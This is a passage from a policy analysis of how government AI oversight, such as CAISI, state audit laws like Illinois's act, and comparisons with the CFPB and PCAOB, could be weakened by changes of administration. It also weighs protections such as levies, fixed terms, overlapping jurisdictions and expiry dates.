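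CAISI has had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

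CAISI also lost influence. Trump's June executive order on AI didn't mention it, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* points out. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable model days before the government restricted it, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

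Then officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, asked the Commerce Department to justify the restriction. CAISI still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the UK AI Security Institute in July. But an agency that can publish criticism only of foreign models is of limited use for checking American developers.

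In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered the executive branch to use his preferred term for AI.

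In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), two former officials who requested anonymity said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions.

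Both outcomes are possible, but the informality is itself a problem. Without a written transfer of authority, Congress cannot easily find out who can overrule a test result. If a worrying finding disappeared, each office could say that the other had decided.

CAISI is an imperfect test of government supervision because it has no power over developers. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's role into law, which Transformer argues would help protect it from political interference. But legal status isn't the only thing that matters. Britain's institute, which also has no statute of its own, was founded by a Conservative government in 2023 and kept growing after Labour won the 2024 election because the new government wanted it too.

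### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a harder test, because Congress gave it many of the protections that an AI supervisor might want. A 2010 law created it and gave it the power to examine lenders. The Federal Reserve funds it, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its funding each year.

The new administration shrank the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work anyway. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 1 December 2026, the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case since adopting its new priorities, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau says the changes reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority. It did not answer GAO's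 questions about trends in its supervision.

Independent funding didn't protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from a change of government. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next instalment of funding. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

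Courts did more to protect jobs. In June 2026, a federal appeals court blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July, a judge approved an agreement pausing mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Even so, 679 employees, almost 40% of the workforce, had retired or left voluntarily by then.

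A judge can forbid a mass dismissal much more easily than decide which lenders an agency should examine. An AI law could give judges a clearer rule to enforce by requiring a minimum number of examinations. American banking law already requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 or 18 months. A yearly audit mandate has the same advantage, because anyone can see whether a year has passed without an audit.

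### The president's power to fire regulators

Until 2026, Congress could try to protect an agency by giving its leaders fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. It held that the president can fire the Federal Trade Commission's members at will because the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look legally weak. An AI agency that could order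 a developer to change its safeguards would almost certainly exercise executive power too.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection from removal because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". Congress could try to protect AI examiners by placing them at the Federal Reserve. But the dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble its historical predecessors to keep its exemption, and supervising AI companies would make it resemble them less.

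Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, which stop an agency from acting when too few members are present, and supermajority votes. If an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act, the majority has to persuade at least one member of the other party.

These rules can backfire by leaving the agency unable to supervise anyone. A president who wanted less oversight could fire the two opposition members and leave the commission one vote short of the four it needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump fired one of its members. Requiring four votes only for decisions that weaken oversight, such as closing an examination early, would be safer. Firing members would then make it harder to drop an examination, although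 the majority could still neglect it.

The best argument that an audit mandate would survive a change of government is that the president can't fire a private auditor's staff. A mandate also makes it harder for a hostile president to use routine examinations to punish a developer. But a president who controls the office that licenses auditors can still pressure them.

### How audit duties wear away

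The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB in 2002, also required listed companies to have their auditors assess their internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, before they ever had to comply. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies with under $1 billion in revenue for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with revenue under $100 million.

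Democrats controlled Congress in 2010, and both parties supported the 2012 law, so the duty shrank under governments that were not hostile to it. But the largest companies must still get these audits after four changes of president, so the requirement has survived better than the CFPB's examinations.

An AI mandate could shrink in the same way. If Illinois raised its revenue threshold from $500 million to $5 billion, it would exempt two of the five developers in the earlier cost example. A narrower exemption, for models that a company uses only internally, could do more damage. Every developer would still get its yearly audit, but the auditor in the invented case would have no reason to look for the missing safety test.

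The public body behind an audit duty is more exposed. In April 2025 a House committee voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The proposal became part of a budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern the budget. In June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this proposal didn't qualify and would need 60 votes, so it was dropped from the bill.

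Funding by levy did not protect the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its money comes from fees on listed companies and brokers, not from Congress, according to the CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025). Ho (2025) explains in *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule* that the abolition plan would have ended the fees that supplied most of the board's funding. The board survived because of a Senate rule, the Byrd Rule.

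The leaders of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board have changed with the government too. The SEC appoints the board, and it removed the chair in 2021, a few months after President Biden took office. In July 2025 the next chair resigned at the request of President Trump's SEC chairman.

If the plan to abolish the board had passed, companies would still have hired auditors every year, so in that sense the mandate would have survived. But public inspection seems to be part of what makes those audits rigorous. The SEC might have inspected audit firms just as well as the board, or it might have neglected the work, and the number of audits would have been the same either way.

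### Federal override of state audits

Congress can also override a state mandate. White House advisers have pushed for it to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The June 2026 draft includes a three-year override. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and still let state attorneys general enforce the national standards. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a national maximum.

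If such an override had begun in January 2027, Illinois's own audits, due to start in January 2028, would have had to wait until 2030. The draft would have required developers to have a licensed auditor in the meantime, but Transformer reports that CAISI would have licensed and overseen those auditors after being moved elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The audit requirement would therefore have depended on an agency that lost two directors within four months.

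### Why a mandate needs a public body

An audit mandate depends on officials to decide who counts as a qualified auditor, receive the reports, recheck some of them and punish developers that don't comply. If the developer in the invented case decides in September not to hire an auditor, no audit firm can force it to. Under the Illinois act, only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

A licensing office that opposed the mandate could weaken it in several ways. It could approve almost any applicant, which would let developers shop for the most lenient auditor. It could approve nobody, then suspend the requirement because there were no licensed auditors. Or it could keep licensing good auditors and ignore their reports. The SEC's repeated postponements for small companies show that an official can delay a legal duty for years without repealing it.

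Publication makes government neglect somewhat less harmful. If officials tell an agency to stop publishing, the public may learn nothing more. The Illinois act requires the developer to publish a redacted report, so customers and journalists can still read about a skipped test even if the attorney general ignores it. They would learn more if the auditor redacted and published the report instead. The developer could still argue for removing dangerous details, but it couldn't hide an embarrassing finding just because a friendly administration did nothing.

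### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it makes harder | What a government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Starving the agency through the annual budget | Refuse to spend the money, or abolish the agency along with its levy |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Leaving a friendly official in office indefinitely | Fire federal commissioners before their terms end |
| Several jurisdictions | Ending all oversight with one election | Override state laws, or put pressure on foreign regulators |
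| Expiry date on the oversight law | Keeping an outdated law by default | Let a useful law lapse |
| Expiry date on a federal override | Blocking state laws indefinitely | Renew the override |

Overlapping jurisdictions look like the most useful protection, because the president can't dismiss the Illinois attorney general or the staff of the EU AI Office. Suppose Illinois, California and the EU each had a 30% chance of abandoning oversight over ten years. If those decisions were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 2.7%. But one act of Congress could override both states. If Congress had a 30% chance of doing that, independent of the EU's decision, and the states never abandoned oversight on their own, the chance of losing all three would be 9%.

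The EU isn't entirely safe from American pressure either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties. The centre, which tests frontier models, is therefore also supposed to resist some of the foreign rules that could serve as a backup.

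Expiry dates are easy to get wrong as a protection, because they can make an audit law easier to end. Most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, so 41 senators who support a permanent audit law can usually block its repeal, but if the law expires after five years, 41 opponents can end it by blocking its renewal. Congress could still require a review every five years, since thresholds and tests will go out of date, and have the audits continue if it fails to agree on changes.

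It makes more sense to put expiry dates on exemptions. For example, a regulator might suspend audits for 90 days because no qualified auditor was available. If the suspension ended automatically unless a named official renewed it and published the reason, an administration that wanted to abandon the audits would have to keep renewing the suspension and giving its reasons publicly.
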